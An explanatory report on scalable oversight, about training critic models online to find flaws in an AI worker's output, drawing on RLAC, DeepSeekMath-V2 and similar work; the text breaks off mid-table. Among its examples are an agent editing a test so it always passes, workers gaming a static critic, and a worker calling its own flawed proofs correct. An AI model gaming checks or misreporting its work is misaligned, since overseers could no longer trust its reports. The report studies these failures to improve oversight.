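# Supervising an AI model with a critic trained online to find flaws in its work

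## What problem does a critic solve, and what are the parts of the system?

In AI safety research, a critic is an AI model that searches another model's work for flaws and reports them. The supervised model is called the worker. Developers use critics when the worker produces more than people can read, or work that people cannot easily judge. The critic's reports can help a person decide whether to accept a piece of work, and can also supply the scores used to train the worker. As the worker learns, it makes new kinds of mistakes, so several research groups now keep training the critic while the worker changes. This approach is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems when competent human attention is scarce.

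### Long work and hard work

Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) to move its billing records to a new database. The agent hands over a log of 200 steps, including files it read, scripts it wrote and commands it ran, with a final report that everything works. A competent engineer needs an hour to check ten steps, so checking the whole log takes 20 hours. If the log contains a single faulty step and the engineer checks only ten steps picked at random, the chance that the faulty step is among them is 5%.

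A company might pay for 20 hours of an engineer's time once, but training requires the same judgment many thousands of times. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used on the order of 100,000 graded outputs to train a model directly on an expert's scores, with a stronger model playing the expert. Grading 100,000 logs at 20 hours each would take two million hours, a year's work for about 1,000 engineers.

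Real logs reach this length. The 1,140 failed agent runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) averaged 156 steps. Six minutes a step is also quick for difficult material. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematical experts graded 1,860 steps of model-written solutions to competition problems. This took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes a step.

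Even after reading all of the work, a reader can be unsure where it went wrong. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly lodging prices as the price of two nights. It later corrected its food and activity budget but left the lodging total unchanged. Across their collection, a median of 48 further steps followed the decisive error. When two annotators read the same failed run, they named the same step as the origin of the failure in only 40.3% of cases, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%.

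The billing log is long, but an engineer with enough hours could check any step of it. Other work is hard, and giving the same reviewer more hours does little good. Someone who knows no number theory can look at a step in a proof for a week without learning whether it holds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two common definitions of scalable oversight. One, from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, is about making effective use of limited human oversight in training, which fits long work. The other, from Bowman and colleagues in 2022, is about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, which fits hard work.

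Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of its newly merged code as of May 2026, and describes human code review as a new bottleneck. This shows that the volume problem has arrived, but not how far off the difficulty problem is.

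A critic's job is easier when the work is long than when it is difficult. In long work, the critic may only need to tell the engineer to look at step 61. If the work is difficult, a person who can't judge step 61 may also be unable to judge a criticism of it, and the critic then has to supply evidence that the person can assess.

### One piece of work, four roles

The worker in the example is the agent that produces the 200 steps. The critic reads as much of the log as its computing budget allows and writes a critique, which is a report that names at least one alleged flaw. Suppose it reports that the script in step 61 ignores time zones, so that an invoice issued at 23:30 on 31 March is assigned to April.

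The critic could be wrong, so the system needs a validator to confirm or reject the allegation. In this example, the validator is a program that runs the script on an invoice with that date and checks which month it outputs. In other settings, the validator may be a lookup in a source, another model or a person.

The judge, a person or a model, then gives the work a verdict or score. In this case the engineer reads the critique and the result of the run, notices that later steps rely on the faulty dates, and sends the work back after a few minutes. If the critic had found nothing, the engineer would know much less, because one confirmed flaw can justify rejecting the work, but finding no flaws justifies accepting it only to the extent that the critic is good at finding them.

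Published systems sometimes merge these roles. One task in *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, 2025) is to write short biographies. The critic picks one claim that is likely to be false, and a validator checks it against Wikipedia. The result of that check is the score, so the system needs no separate judge.

The names also vary from paper to paper. The worker is the "generator" in *RLAC*, the "actor" in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), the "proposer" in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), and the "prover" in research on prover-verifier games. The critic is a "discriminator" in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) and a "verifier" in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes a model for writing and checking mathematical proofs. "Verifier" is the most confusing of these words, because Ye and Benton use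 it for unit tests and answer keys, which this report calls validators. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls its worker the "policy" and uses the word "critic", but its critic only classifies an answer as coming from an expert or from the worker and need not name any flaw.

### How a verdict changes the worker

Reinforcement learning uses verdicts to change the worker. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so repeated sampling on the same task yields different outputs. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as a loop in which the model generates outputs, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

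If two of eight attempts at the billing task score 1 and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used family of methods, compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. In the simplest version, the two attempts that scored 1 get +0.75 each and the others get −0.25. The update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of those two attempts slightly more probable and the text of the other six slightly less. The worker isn't given a correct migration to learn from. It learns about the task only through the score, so mistakes in the score also affect what it learns.

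This makes reward hacking possible, where an agent raises its measured reward without doing the work better. For example, the billing agent could edit the test that compares old and new totals so that it always passes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents multi-step tasks with similar shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with functions used in the evaluation. DeepSeek-V3 exploited these shortcuts at a rate of 0.6%, and R1-Zero, a variant further trained with reinforcement learning, did so at a rate of 13.9%. This suggests that the extra training caused the difference but doesn't prove it, because the comparison covers only one family of models.

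Online training means training the critic on new outputs from the current worker, and repeating this as the worker changes. Suppose a critic trained in March on outputs from a worker that often mishandled time zones. By June the worker handles time zones well but has begun to suppress error messages. An online critic would by then have trained on examples of the new flaw, while a static critic, whose training stopped in March, would keep looking for the old one.

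Ye and Benton measured a related effect when they trained a small model to write stories against a fixed grader of similar strength. A stronger model's ratings of the stories rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred training steps. At the peak, training against the fixed grader had produced only 8% of the improvement from direct expert scoring. Their grader gave scores rather than critiques, so the result applies to critics only by analogy. Keeping the critic current, often through adversarial training in which worker and critic compete, is a separate topic.

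"Critic" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, the critic is a value function that takes a prompt and the part of the answer written so far, and estimates the reward still to come as a single number. Besta and colleagues note that this estimate makes the updates less noisy, but that many recent systems drop the value function to save memory. Papers call such systems "critic-free", even if a second model writes critiques of every output. The two meanings occasionally overlap. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), the critic inside the actor-critic loop writes text that explains how good an action is. Below, "critic" always means the model that looks for flaws and reports them.

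This report uses two more working labels that are not settled terms in the literature. "Batch judging" means fully evaluating every output in a training batch. The closest published term is "enumerative verification", which *RLAC* uses for checking every fact in an output. "Sparse checking" means validating only a few outputs, steps or claims, which are chosen at random, picked by the critic, or selected because the models are least certain about them.

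### Measuring a critic

Suppose the billing log contains ten real flaws and the critic reports eight flaws, six of which are real. Its precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, is six out of eight, or 75%. Its recall, the share of real flaws that it reports, is six out of ten, or 60%. A critic that flags all 200 steps has perfect recall but doesn't help the engineer tell which steps are flawed.

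*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple formula to weigh missed flaws against false alarms in OpenAI's automated code reviewer. The value of showing a report is the chance that it is correct times the benefit of catching the flaw, minus the effort of checking the report, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. Suppose catching a real flaw saves five hours, checking a report takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes one more hour. If 75% of reports are correct, each saves three hours on average. If only 10% are correct, each wastes almost an hour on average, and the company would do better to switch the critic off. The OpenAI team accepted somewhat lower recall in the reviewer engineers use in return for fewer false alarms. For checks during training, they prefer higher recall, even with more false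 alarms.

Recall is harder to measure than precision. A validator can check the eight reports one by one, but counting the flaws the critic missed requires knowing about all ten.

### Is checking easier than finding?

The arrangement assumes that checking a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, and that finding it is easier than doing the work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early critique model built at OpenAI, calls the first of these a key assumption and gives the example of a software bug.

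An artificial task from Saunders and colleagues illustrates both parts of the premise. The worker receives a logical formula made of many short clauses, such as "a is true, or f is false, or e is true", and must find values for the variables that satisfy every clause. With 30 variables there are about a billion combinations, and for every known method the worst-case search grows rapidly as variables are added. A critic given a proposed answer only has to go through the clauses until one fails. Whoever checks the critique only has to look at that clause and the values of its three variables. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which critiques are easy to evaluate, so this example isn't evidence that the premise holds elsewhere.

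*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that evaluating an answer is generally easier than producing one, because only producing it requires searching a vast space of possibilities. The paper adds that when no exact test exists, the evaluation is itself an approximate judgment, so choosing outputs by it raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any of them is correct.

Software is the favorable case when the critic can supply a failing test, because anyone can run the test to check the critic's claim, such as that an invoice from 23:30 on 31 March lands in the wrong month. Finding that input took some thought, but far less than writing the migration. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. However, as the reviewer's budget shrank, its recall dropped faster on model-written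 code than on human-written code, and the test set contained only bugs that people had already identified.

The premise also depends on how capable the critic is. On the competition problems in Pandit and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. But it distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones with a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models failed at this because they marked nearly every step as correct.

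Doing a task is sometimes easier than checking someone else's work on it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives an example with graphs, which are networks of points and links. Anyone can produce two graphs with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but checking whether an arbitrary pair from someone else differs in structure can take much longer.

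A strategy paper that leaves something out is the more important exception. Imagine that a retailer's paper recommends opening stores in a new country but never mentions that the main supplier cannot deliver there. Every sentence in it may be true. To notice the gap, a critic has to work out what a good paper would have considered, which is a large part of writing one. Checking the critic's complaint is also slow. A reviewer can see at once that the paper doesn't mention the supplier, but finding out whether that should change the recommendation may take weeks, and there is no test to run.

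Experiments on simpler material show that models are much worse at detecting omissions than other errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, corrected notes of medical consultations against the transcripts, then added, altered or removed a fact. They measured how often a model scored the flawed note below the corrected one, with 0.5 equivalent to chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in lists of acceptable answers, and models detected wrong additions six to seven times as often as omissions. The weakness may lie more in current models than in reviewing itself, since physicians in an earlier study cited by Fox and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors.

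Models regain some of their ability to detect omissions when they first list the facts established in the consultation and then check the note for each one. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones. It relies on a transcript, which determines what the note should contain. The critic of a strategy paper has no comparable list of what the paper should contain, and writing one would mean redoing much of the strategist's work.

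## How are the critic and the worker trained together?

The critic and the worker are trained in a loop. Each round uses the validator's findings on the worker's latest outputs to update both models. *RLAC*, which appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and at the ICLR conference in 2026, derives such a loop from a strict definition of correct work and tests what happens when the critic stops learning. In its experiments, the worker writes short biographies or computer programs.

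### From a full checklist to one search

*RLAC* counts an output as correct only if it meets every requirement of its task. In a biography, each claim has to be true. In a program, each possible input has to produce the right result. Let R(a, c) be 1 if output a meets requirement c, and 0 if it does not. The product of all these values is 1 if every requirement holds, and a single violation makes it 0. The same is true of their minimum, so for n requirements:

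R(a, c₁) × R(a, c₂) × … × R(a, cₙ) = the minimum of R(a, c) over all c

Rewriting the product this way saves no work by itself. An eight-sentence biography contains about 30 separate claims, and a program can have endlessly many inputs. But one violated requirement is enough to establish that the minimum is 0, so a critic that can locate it makes the rest of the list unnecessary. *RLAC* therefore replaces the minimum over requirements with a minimum over critics:

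max over workers, min over critics, of the average of R(a, c)

Here c is the requirement the critic picks after reading a. Training changes the worker to raise the average and the critic to lower it.

The replacement is exact only if the critic finds a violation whenever one exists and the validator judges it correctly. Real critics miss some violations. If 60% of the worker's outputs contain a violation and the critic finds one in half of those outputs, the average reward is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, although only 40% of the outputs are correct.

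This would do little harm if the critic caught every kind of flaw equally often, because the reward could then rise only if flawed outputs became rarer. In practice, a critic catches some kinds more often than others. A worker that halves its share of flawed outputs to 30% raises its reward to 0.85, but one that stays at 60% and drifts toward flaws that the critic finds only 10% of the time gets 0.94. With a static critic, a worker can therefore raise its reward more by changing the kind of flaws it produces than by producing fewer flawed outputs. Online training is meant to remove this advantage.

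The definition is also all-or-nothing, so a biography with one false claim counts as no better than one with ten. An imperfect critic reduces this problem, because the biography with more false claims would lose more often. Even a critic that picked one of a biography's 30 claims at random would pick a false one 3% of the time if one were false and 33% of the time if ten were.

### One round of training

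*RLAC* repeats these steps:

1. The worker writes several outputs for the same prompt, ten for a biography and eight for a program.
2. The critic reads each output and alleges one flaw in it.
3. The validator confirms or rejects the allegation.
4. If the validator confirms it, the critic gets 1 and the worker gets 0. If the validator rejects it, the critic gets 0 and the worker gets 1.
5. The critic writes several more allegations about each output, which the validator also checks. These serve to train the critic.
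6. A preference update makes well-rewarded biographies, programs and allegations more probable. The next round starts with the updated models.

In the biography experiments, the critic and the worker start from the same Qwen3 model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The critic is prompted to pick the sentence with the clearest factual error and state the wrong claim in at most eight words. The validator first confirms that the sentence contains the claim, so that the critic gets no reward for an error it made up, and then looks the claim up in Wikipedia.

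For programs, the critic writes only a test input. The validator runs that input through the worker's program and a reference solution, and counts a different result or a crash as a bug. The researchers took the reference solutions from an existing coding model and kept those that passed the dataset's original tests. Neither the worker nor the critic sees these solutions. Because a model had already solved every problem in the experiment, a developer supervising work that nobody has done before would need another validator.

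One task was to write a function that resizes a drawing canvas and fills the added area with empty pixels. The worker's function returned a canvas of the right size but erased the drawing. Before training, the critic proposed a test that enlarges an empty canvas, which the faulty function passes because there is nothing to erase. After training, it proposed a test that enlarges a canvas of four filled pixels, which exposes the bug.

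### Three biographies worked by hand

For example, the worker writes three biographies of Helen Marsh, a fictional chemist who was born in Leeds in 1931, studied in Glasgow and won a national medal in 1968. The critic makes one allegation about each biography.

| Biography | False claim in it | Critic's allegation | Validator | Worker's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Born in York | Birthplace is wrong | Confirms | 0 | 1 |
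| 2 | None | Year of the medal is wrong | Rejects | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Studied in Edinburgh | Year of birth is wrong | Rejects | 1 | 0 |

Biography 3 gets full reward despite its error, because the critic checked a different part of the text. The worker's training data now consist of two pairs, in which biographies 2 and 3 are each preferred to biography 1.

*RLAC* trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. For the preferred text, let g be its probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the model called the reference. Let b be the same ratio for the rejected text. Training reduces the following quantity, called the loss:

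loss = −log σ(β × (log g − log b))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the reference.

Before the update, the model and the reference are identical, so g and b are both 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the update doubles the probability of biography 2 and halves that of biography 1, the loss falls to 0.626 with β at 0.1. The opposite change would raise it to 0.765. As the gap between g and b widens, each further step reduces the loss by less, so a single pair has a limited effect on the model. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference before these reductions shrink.

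The loss compares whole texts, and the worker never reads the critique, so nothing in the update identifies York as the error. The worker can learn that York is wrong only over many pairs, in which biographies that mention York lose more often than those that mention Leeds. The second pair likewise makes all of biography 3 more probable, including the false sentence about Edinburgh.

The critic's update can correct this in later rounds. Suppose the critic writes four more allegations about each biography. For biography 1, the validator confirms the one about York and rejects the other three. The critic then trains with the same loss on three pairs, each with the confirmed allegation as the preferred text and one of the others as the rejected text. Biography 2 yields no pairs, since all four allegations fail. For biography 3, one of the four names Edinburgh, so after training the critic is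 more likely to question the university, and biographies with that error begin to lose.

*RLAC*'s experiments differ from the algorithm as written in one detail. The critic made four allegations per biography and two per program, and an output had to survive all of them to count as preferred. With four allegations, biography 3 would probably have failed. But fewer outputs survive when there are more allegations. If each allegation had an independent 40% chance of being right, 36% of outputs would survive two allegations but only 13% would survive four. With four, about a quarter of groups of ten biographies would have no survivors, and the worker would have no pair to learn from.

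### What happens when the critic stops learning

*RLAC* repeats the training with a static critic. In the programming experiment, the share of the static critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the online critic's share stayed above 39%.

The falling rate most plausibly means that the worker had moved toward bugs that the static critic's tests missed. The rate can also fall because a better worker leaves fewer bugs to find, but the worker with the static critic ended up slightly worse than the other one. Chance in the choice of tests is also an unlikely explanation, because each round produces 32,000 tests, with 2,000 problems, eight programs per problem and two tests per program.

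The effect on the finished worker is much less certain. *RLAC* reports final scores of 92.1% with the static critic and 93.3% with the online critic on HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 programming problems. Those scores correspond to 151 and 153 solved problems, compared with 150 before any training. Even if the two workers disagreed on only two problems and were equally good, the one trained with the online critic would win both by chance one time in four. When the researchers took the reference solutions from another model, GPT-4o, the worker trained with the online critic also scored 92.1%, the same as the worker trained with the static critic. The HumanEval scores alone give almost no reason to prefer an online critic.

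The biographies are more informative. The table gives averages per biography for 50 people who did not appear in training, with the smaller Qwen3 model as the worker.

| Training condition | Correct facts | False facts | Share of facts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Random validator labels | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |
| Static critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
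| Online critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The static critic did slightly better on the share of correct facts, the main measure in this experiment. The gap of 0.008 is too small to be meaningful, because the standard deviation across three repeated runs of the full method was 0.016. The difference in the number of correct facts is clearer. The worker with the online critic gave 3.8 more correct facts per biography, and the standard deviation across the repeated runs was only 0.31. *RLAC* does not report repeated runs for the static critic, so its variability is unknown. For the other methods with repeated runs, the standard deviation was at most 1.0, still far less than 3.8.

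Both workers learned to make fewer claims. With the online critic, the average biography lost about seven false facts and gained two correct ones. With the static critic, it lost about eight false facts and two correct ones, so the worker raised its score partly by saying less. The training objective does not prevent this, because the critic looks only for false claims and not for missing true ones. The worker trained with the online critic kept more correct facts in this run, but the method does not guarantee that it would do so again.

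By the end of training, the validator rejected about 81% of the static critic's allegations and about 60% of the online critic's. The two workers had nearly the same share of false facts, so the static critic had become worse at finding the errors that remained.

The worker's improvement depends on the validator's verdicts. When random labels replaced them, the whole gain of about 0.2 disappeared, and the worker ended at 0.607, below its starting point of 0.619. That drop of 0.012 could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that random labels make a worker worse.

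### Other ways to train the pair

In *RLAC*, the critic gains whatever the worker loses, and vice versa. Other systems reward the two models for different things, and several are cooperative. *RL Tango* (2025) and *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* both train a worker to solve mathematical problems, while *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* covers creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key.

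| System | Order of updates | What earns the worker a reward | What earns the critic a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAC* | Both models in every round | The critic's allegation fails | The critic's allegation holds |
| *RL Tango* | Three worker updates, then one critic update | A correct final answer, and steps that the critic marks as correct | A final verdict that matches the answer key |
| *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* | Both models on every batch | A correct final answer, and passages that the critic accepts | Telling the worker's passages from reference passages, and marks that agree with the final answer |
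| *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* | Critic, then worker, for three rounds | A revised draft that beats the first draft | A critique that names a real weakness and leads the worker to fix it |

The critic in *RL Tango* writes a comment on each step of a solution, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole. Nobody labels the individual steps. The critic's main reward depends only on whether its final verdict is right, and it gets a smaller reward for following the required format, but the researchers found that its marks for single steps improved as well. Early in training, most of the worker's solutions are wrong, so the critic can score well by always answering "incorrect". The critic did collapse into this habit, which made its marks useless to the worker. To fix this, the researchers gave more weight to whichever kind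 of solution was rarer, in inverse proportion to the square root of its frequency. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one. The critic also trained alone for 40 training steps before its marks began to affect the worker.

With this critic, the worker solved 81.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500, compared with 74.6% after the same number of worker updates without a critic, a difference of 34 problems. The paper also reports that accuracy doubled on AIME 2025, a harder competition, but that was an increase from three problems to six out of only 30.

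*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* cuts the worker's reasoning into passages of roughly 320 tokens (word fragments), because its critic judged whole solutions unreliably. The critic accepts or rejects each passage, and the worker's reward includes the share accepted. Two attempts with wrong final answers can therefore receive different rewards, so the worker can learn from problems it can't yet solve. Training took 19 hours with the critic limited to 128 tokens per passage, 43 hours without that limit, and 16 hours without a critic.

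In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, the critic writes four critiques of the same first draft, and the worker revises the draft separately for each one. A much larger judge model scores each critique from 1 to 10, together with the draft and the resulting revision. Since the draft and the worker are the same each time, differences in the scores mostly reflect the critiques, and a GRPO update makes the critic more likely to write the higher-scoring critiques. The worker then trains with DPO on pairs in which a revision is preferred to its first draft, so it learns to produce the improved version on its first attempt, without a critique.

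A control experiment tested whether the critiques contributed to the gains from revision. On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks scored out of 100, revising a draft without a critique raised the score by 0.97 points. Revising with a critique of a different draft raised it by 0.55 points, and revising with a critique of the same draft raised it by 2.78.

### How much does keeping the critic current add?

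*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* compares static and online critics. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the worker scored 56.3% on AIME 2024, and adding an off-the-shelf critic made almost no difference (56.7%). The score rose to 58.6% with a critic that the researchers had first trained to judge short passages and then frozen, and to 61.3% when they continued training that critic. Roughly half of the total gain therefore came from preparing the critic and half from continuing to train it. Each score averages 30 attempts per problem, which reduces noise, but the test has only 30 problems, so the 2.7-point gap between the frozen and online critics amounts to less than one problem. The gap was similar on the following year's competition, where the worker scored 42.0% with the frozen critic and 44.3% with the online one.

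*RL Tango* includes a small test in which the worker has to join the last letters of a series of words. With a frozen critic, the worker made no progress for the first 20 steps and finished below a worker trained without any critic. But this critic was inaccurate from the start, so the result may have more to do with its inaccuracy than with its being frozen.

In the writing experiments in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, training the critic and worker alternately scored only slightly higher than training the critic once, but readers preferred its outputs much more often. The worker's WritingBench score was 72.33 at the start, 75.41 with an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic, 75.96 with an 8-billion-parameter critic trained once, and 76.72 after three rounds of alternation. Alternation therefore contributed 0.76 of the 4.39-point gain. When three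 readers compared outputs without knowing their origin, the majority preferred the alternating version for 36 prompts and the version with the static critic for 5, with 8 ties.

It is unclear whether the critic caused this improvement. In the static condition, all 6,000 of the worker's training pairs came from the original worker, while in the alternating condition some came from newer versions of the worker. Training on these newer drafts might have produced some of the improvement by itself, and the experiment has no condition that combines newer drafts with a static critic.

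*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect. Its evaluator writes a short checklist for each set of answers, so it is similar to a critic but not strictly one. After one round of training for both models, the researchers continued to train the same worker, once with the old evaluator and once with an evaluator updated on the worker's latest answers. The updated evaluator produced larger gains on all four writing and conversation benchmarks. Its extra training could have been the reason, but when the researchers gave the evaluator extra training on answers from an older version of the worker instead, its accuracy improved less and sometimes got worse, so more training was apparently not enough without the worker's latest answers.

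That paper also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the worker exploiting the critic. As the worker improves, its answers to a prompt become more alike, and all of them may satisfy the old checklist. If eight answers get the same score, none differs from the average, and the worker learns nothing from them. An evaluator that has seen the current answers can test the points on which they still differ.

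Workers also exploit models that supply only a number. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) trained workers on an arithmetic puzzle against a frozen value model, the older kind of "critic" in reinforcement learning. The worker exploited it within a few hundred updates. A better frozen model did not prevent this, but updating the model on the worker's current attempts did. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues traced poor results in translating colloquial subtitles to a fixed reward model that no longer matched the changing worker.

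A critic trained for one worker can also help train another. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* compares three critics, each trained for a different worker, by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter worker. The critic trained for that worker raised its WritingBench score by 3.63 points. A critic trained for a smaller model of the same family raised it by 2.75, and one trained for a still smaller model of another family raised it by 2.29. Most of what a critic learns about one worker's writing seems to carry over to another's. However, these workers trained in a single stage, so they had little opportunity to drift toward flaws that their critic would miss.

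## What should the critic be rewarded for?

Developers cannot easily measure how useful a critique is, so they reward critics for something simpler. They may reward a critic for reaching the correct overall verdict, leading the worker to a better revised answer, finding a planted error, or providing evidence that a program can check, such as a failing test. A critic can earn some of each reward without saying what is wrong with the work. Most of the methods below therefore combine two conditions, so that a trick that satisfies one fails the other.

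### A correct verdict

*DeepSeekMath-V2* began with verdicts alone. Mathematical experts scored model-written proofs of contest problems. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. The critic had to summarize the flaws in each proof and predict the expert's score. If it kept to the required format, its reward was:

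score reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

For a proof that the expert scored 0, the critic earns 1 by predicting 0, 0.5 by predicting 0.5, and nothing by predicting 1.

The summary of flaws has no effect on this reward. Suppose line 4 of a proof divides both sides of an equation by x − y without ruling out that x equals y, and the expert gives the proof 0. One critic reports the division and predicts 0. Another misses it, reports a nonexistent arithmetic mistake in line 9, and also predicts 0. Both get the full reward. Someone who relied on the second critique would check line 9, find nothing wrong and perhaps accept the proof.

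In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct verdict comes with a bad critique. The models they studied criticize two answers to the same request and pick the better one, so a guess is right half the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique was flawed in 26% of cases, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In mathematical problem-solving, where a lucky guess is much less likely, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning. The percentages for flawed critiques may be too high, because a critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with a human reviewer's, and the reviewer could have missed a valid point.

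The remedy in *DeepSeekMath-V2* is meta-verification, a check on the critique itself. Experts scored a sample of the critic's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the alleged flaws existed and justified the predicted score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these quality scores. The critic then trained with a new reward:

reward = format × score reward × quality score from the meta-verifier

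The format term is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 if not. Because the terms multiply, the critic that invented the mistake in line 9 gets 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. If the developers had averaged the score reward and the quality score instead, the critic would have received 0.5.

On proofs set aside for validation, the critic's average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its predicted proof scores stayed as accurate as before. Evaluating only its verdicts would have missed this improvement. However, the meta-verifier that produced the quality scores had also supplied part of the training reward, so the critic may partly have learned what this particular model accepts. Quality scores from experts would be stronger evidence. Labels that the system later produced through repeated verification and meta-verification agreed well with expert judgment, which is some indirect evidence that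 the improvement was real.

Meta-verification improves precision more directly than recall. If a proof has four fatal gaps and the critic reports one of them, the reported flaw exists and justifies a score of 0. That is enough to decide whether to accept the proof, but someone repairing it needs to know about all four gaps.

Models may need to learn meta-verification too. Wang and colleagues tested it on 49 critiques that they had labeled as sound or unsound. GPT-5 mini judged 24 correctly when asked directly whether each critique was sound, and 42 when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 36 to 45. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses a human reference to train a critic of proofs, with a meta-verifier that rewards agreement with the experts' assessment.

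Wang and colleagues turned this comparison into a bonus that the critic gets only if its verdict is correct. The bonus depends on F1, which combines precision and recall, because rewarding recall alone tended to cause reward hacking. With the bonus, the critic picked the better answer more often on all seven benchmarks, by 1.9 percentage points on average.

Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers collected them for only part of the data and trained another model to predict the bonus for the rest. This model stayed accurate when they kept updating it, but when they froze it, its accuracy fell as the critic's writing changed. The model that grades a critic can therefore go out of date, just as a static critic can.

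*DeepSeekMath-V2* also uses the product of score reward and quality score to make the worker criticize its own proofs. When the developers asked the worker to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They then gave the proof a weight of 0.76 in the worker's reward and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24, so that the worker gets more for admitting an error than for hiding it, and the most for fixing it. A worker that writes a worthless proof gets 0 if it calls the proof flawless and 0.24 if it accurately describes the fatal error, while a correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

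### A better revised answer

Another approach is to show the worker the critique and reward the critic if the worker's next answer is better. This seems closer to what a developer wants, and if there is an answer key, no expert has to read the critique. But *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang et al., 2025) found that using only this reward produces unsatisfactory critics.

Their worker answers a mathematical problem, reads the critique and answers again. Its parameters stay fixed, so only the critic learns. The researchers tried three versions of the reward on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

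| First answer | Revised answer | Reward A: revised answer is correct | Reward B: change in correctness | Reward C: bonus for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Rewards A and B produced what Xi and colleagues call conservative critics, which encourage the worker to keep its answer. These critics protected correct answers but repaired too few wrong ones. The two rewards have similar effects because, for any given first answer, reward B equals reward A minus a constant, so both favor the same critiques. Under reward A, a critic can also do well by approving everything. The smaller worker in the study solved 66% of GSM8K problems without help, so such a critic would earn 0.66 on average if its approval never changed an answer.

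Reward C produced aggressive critics, which repaired more wrong answers but also led the worker to abandon more right ones. This is probably because, as the table shows, the critic gains 1 for repairing a wrong answer and loses only 0.2 for spoiling a right one. A critic that objects to everything therefore gains more than it loses if it repairs more than one wrong answer for every five right answers it spoils.

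With each of the three rewards, the critic became better at recognizing either right answers or wrong answers, but worse at recognizing the other. Xi and colleagues suggest this happened because the rewards depend on what the worker does next, and not directly on whether the critic judged the first answer correctly.

They responded by splitting the training into two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the first answer matches the answer key, and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 1 if the revised answer is correct, plus 0.2 if its verdict is correct, and it is penalized for moving far from the first-stage model.

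The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter worker on MATH, a collection of competition problems. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the revised answer.

| Critic | Correct answers after revision | Correct verdicts on first answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
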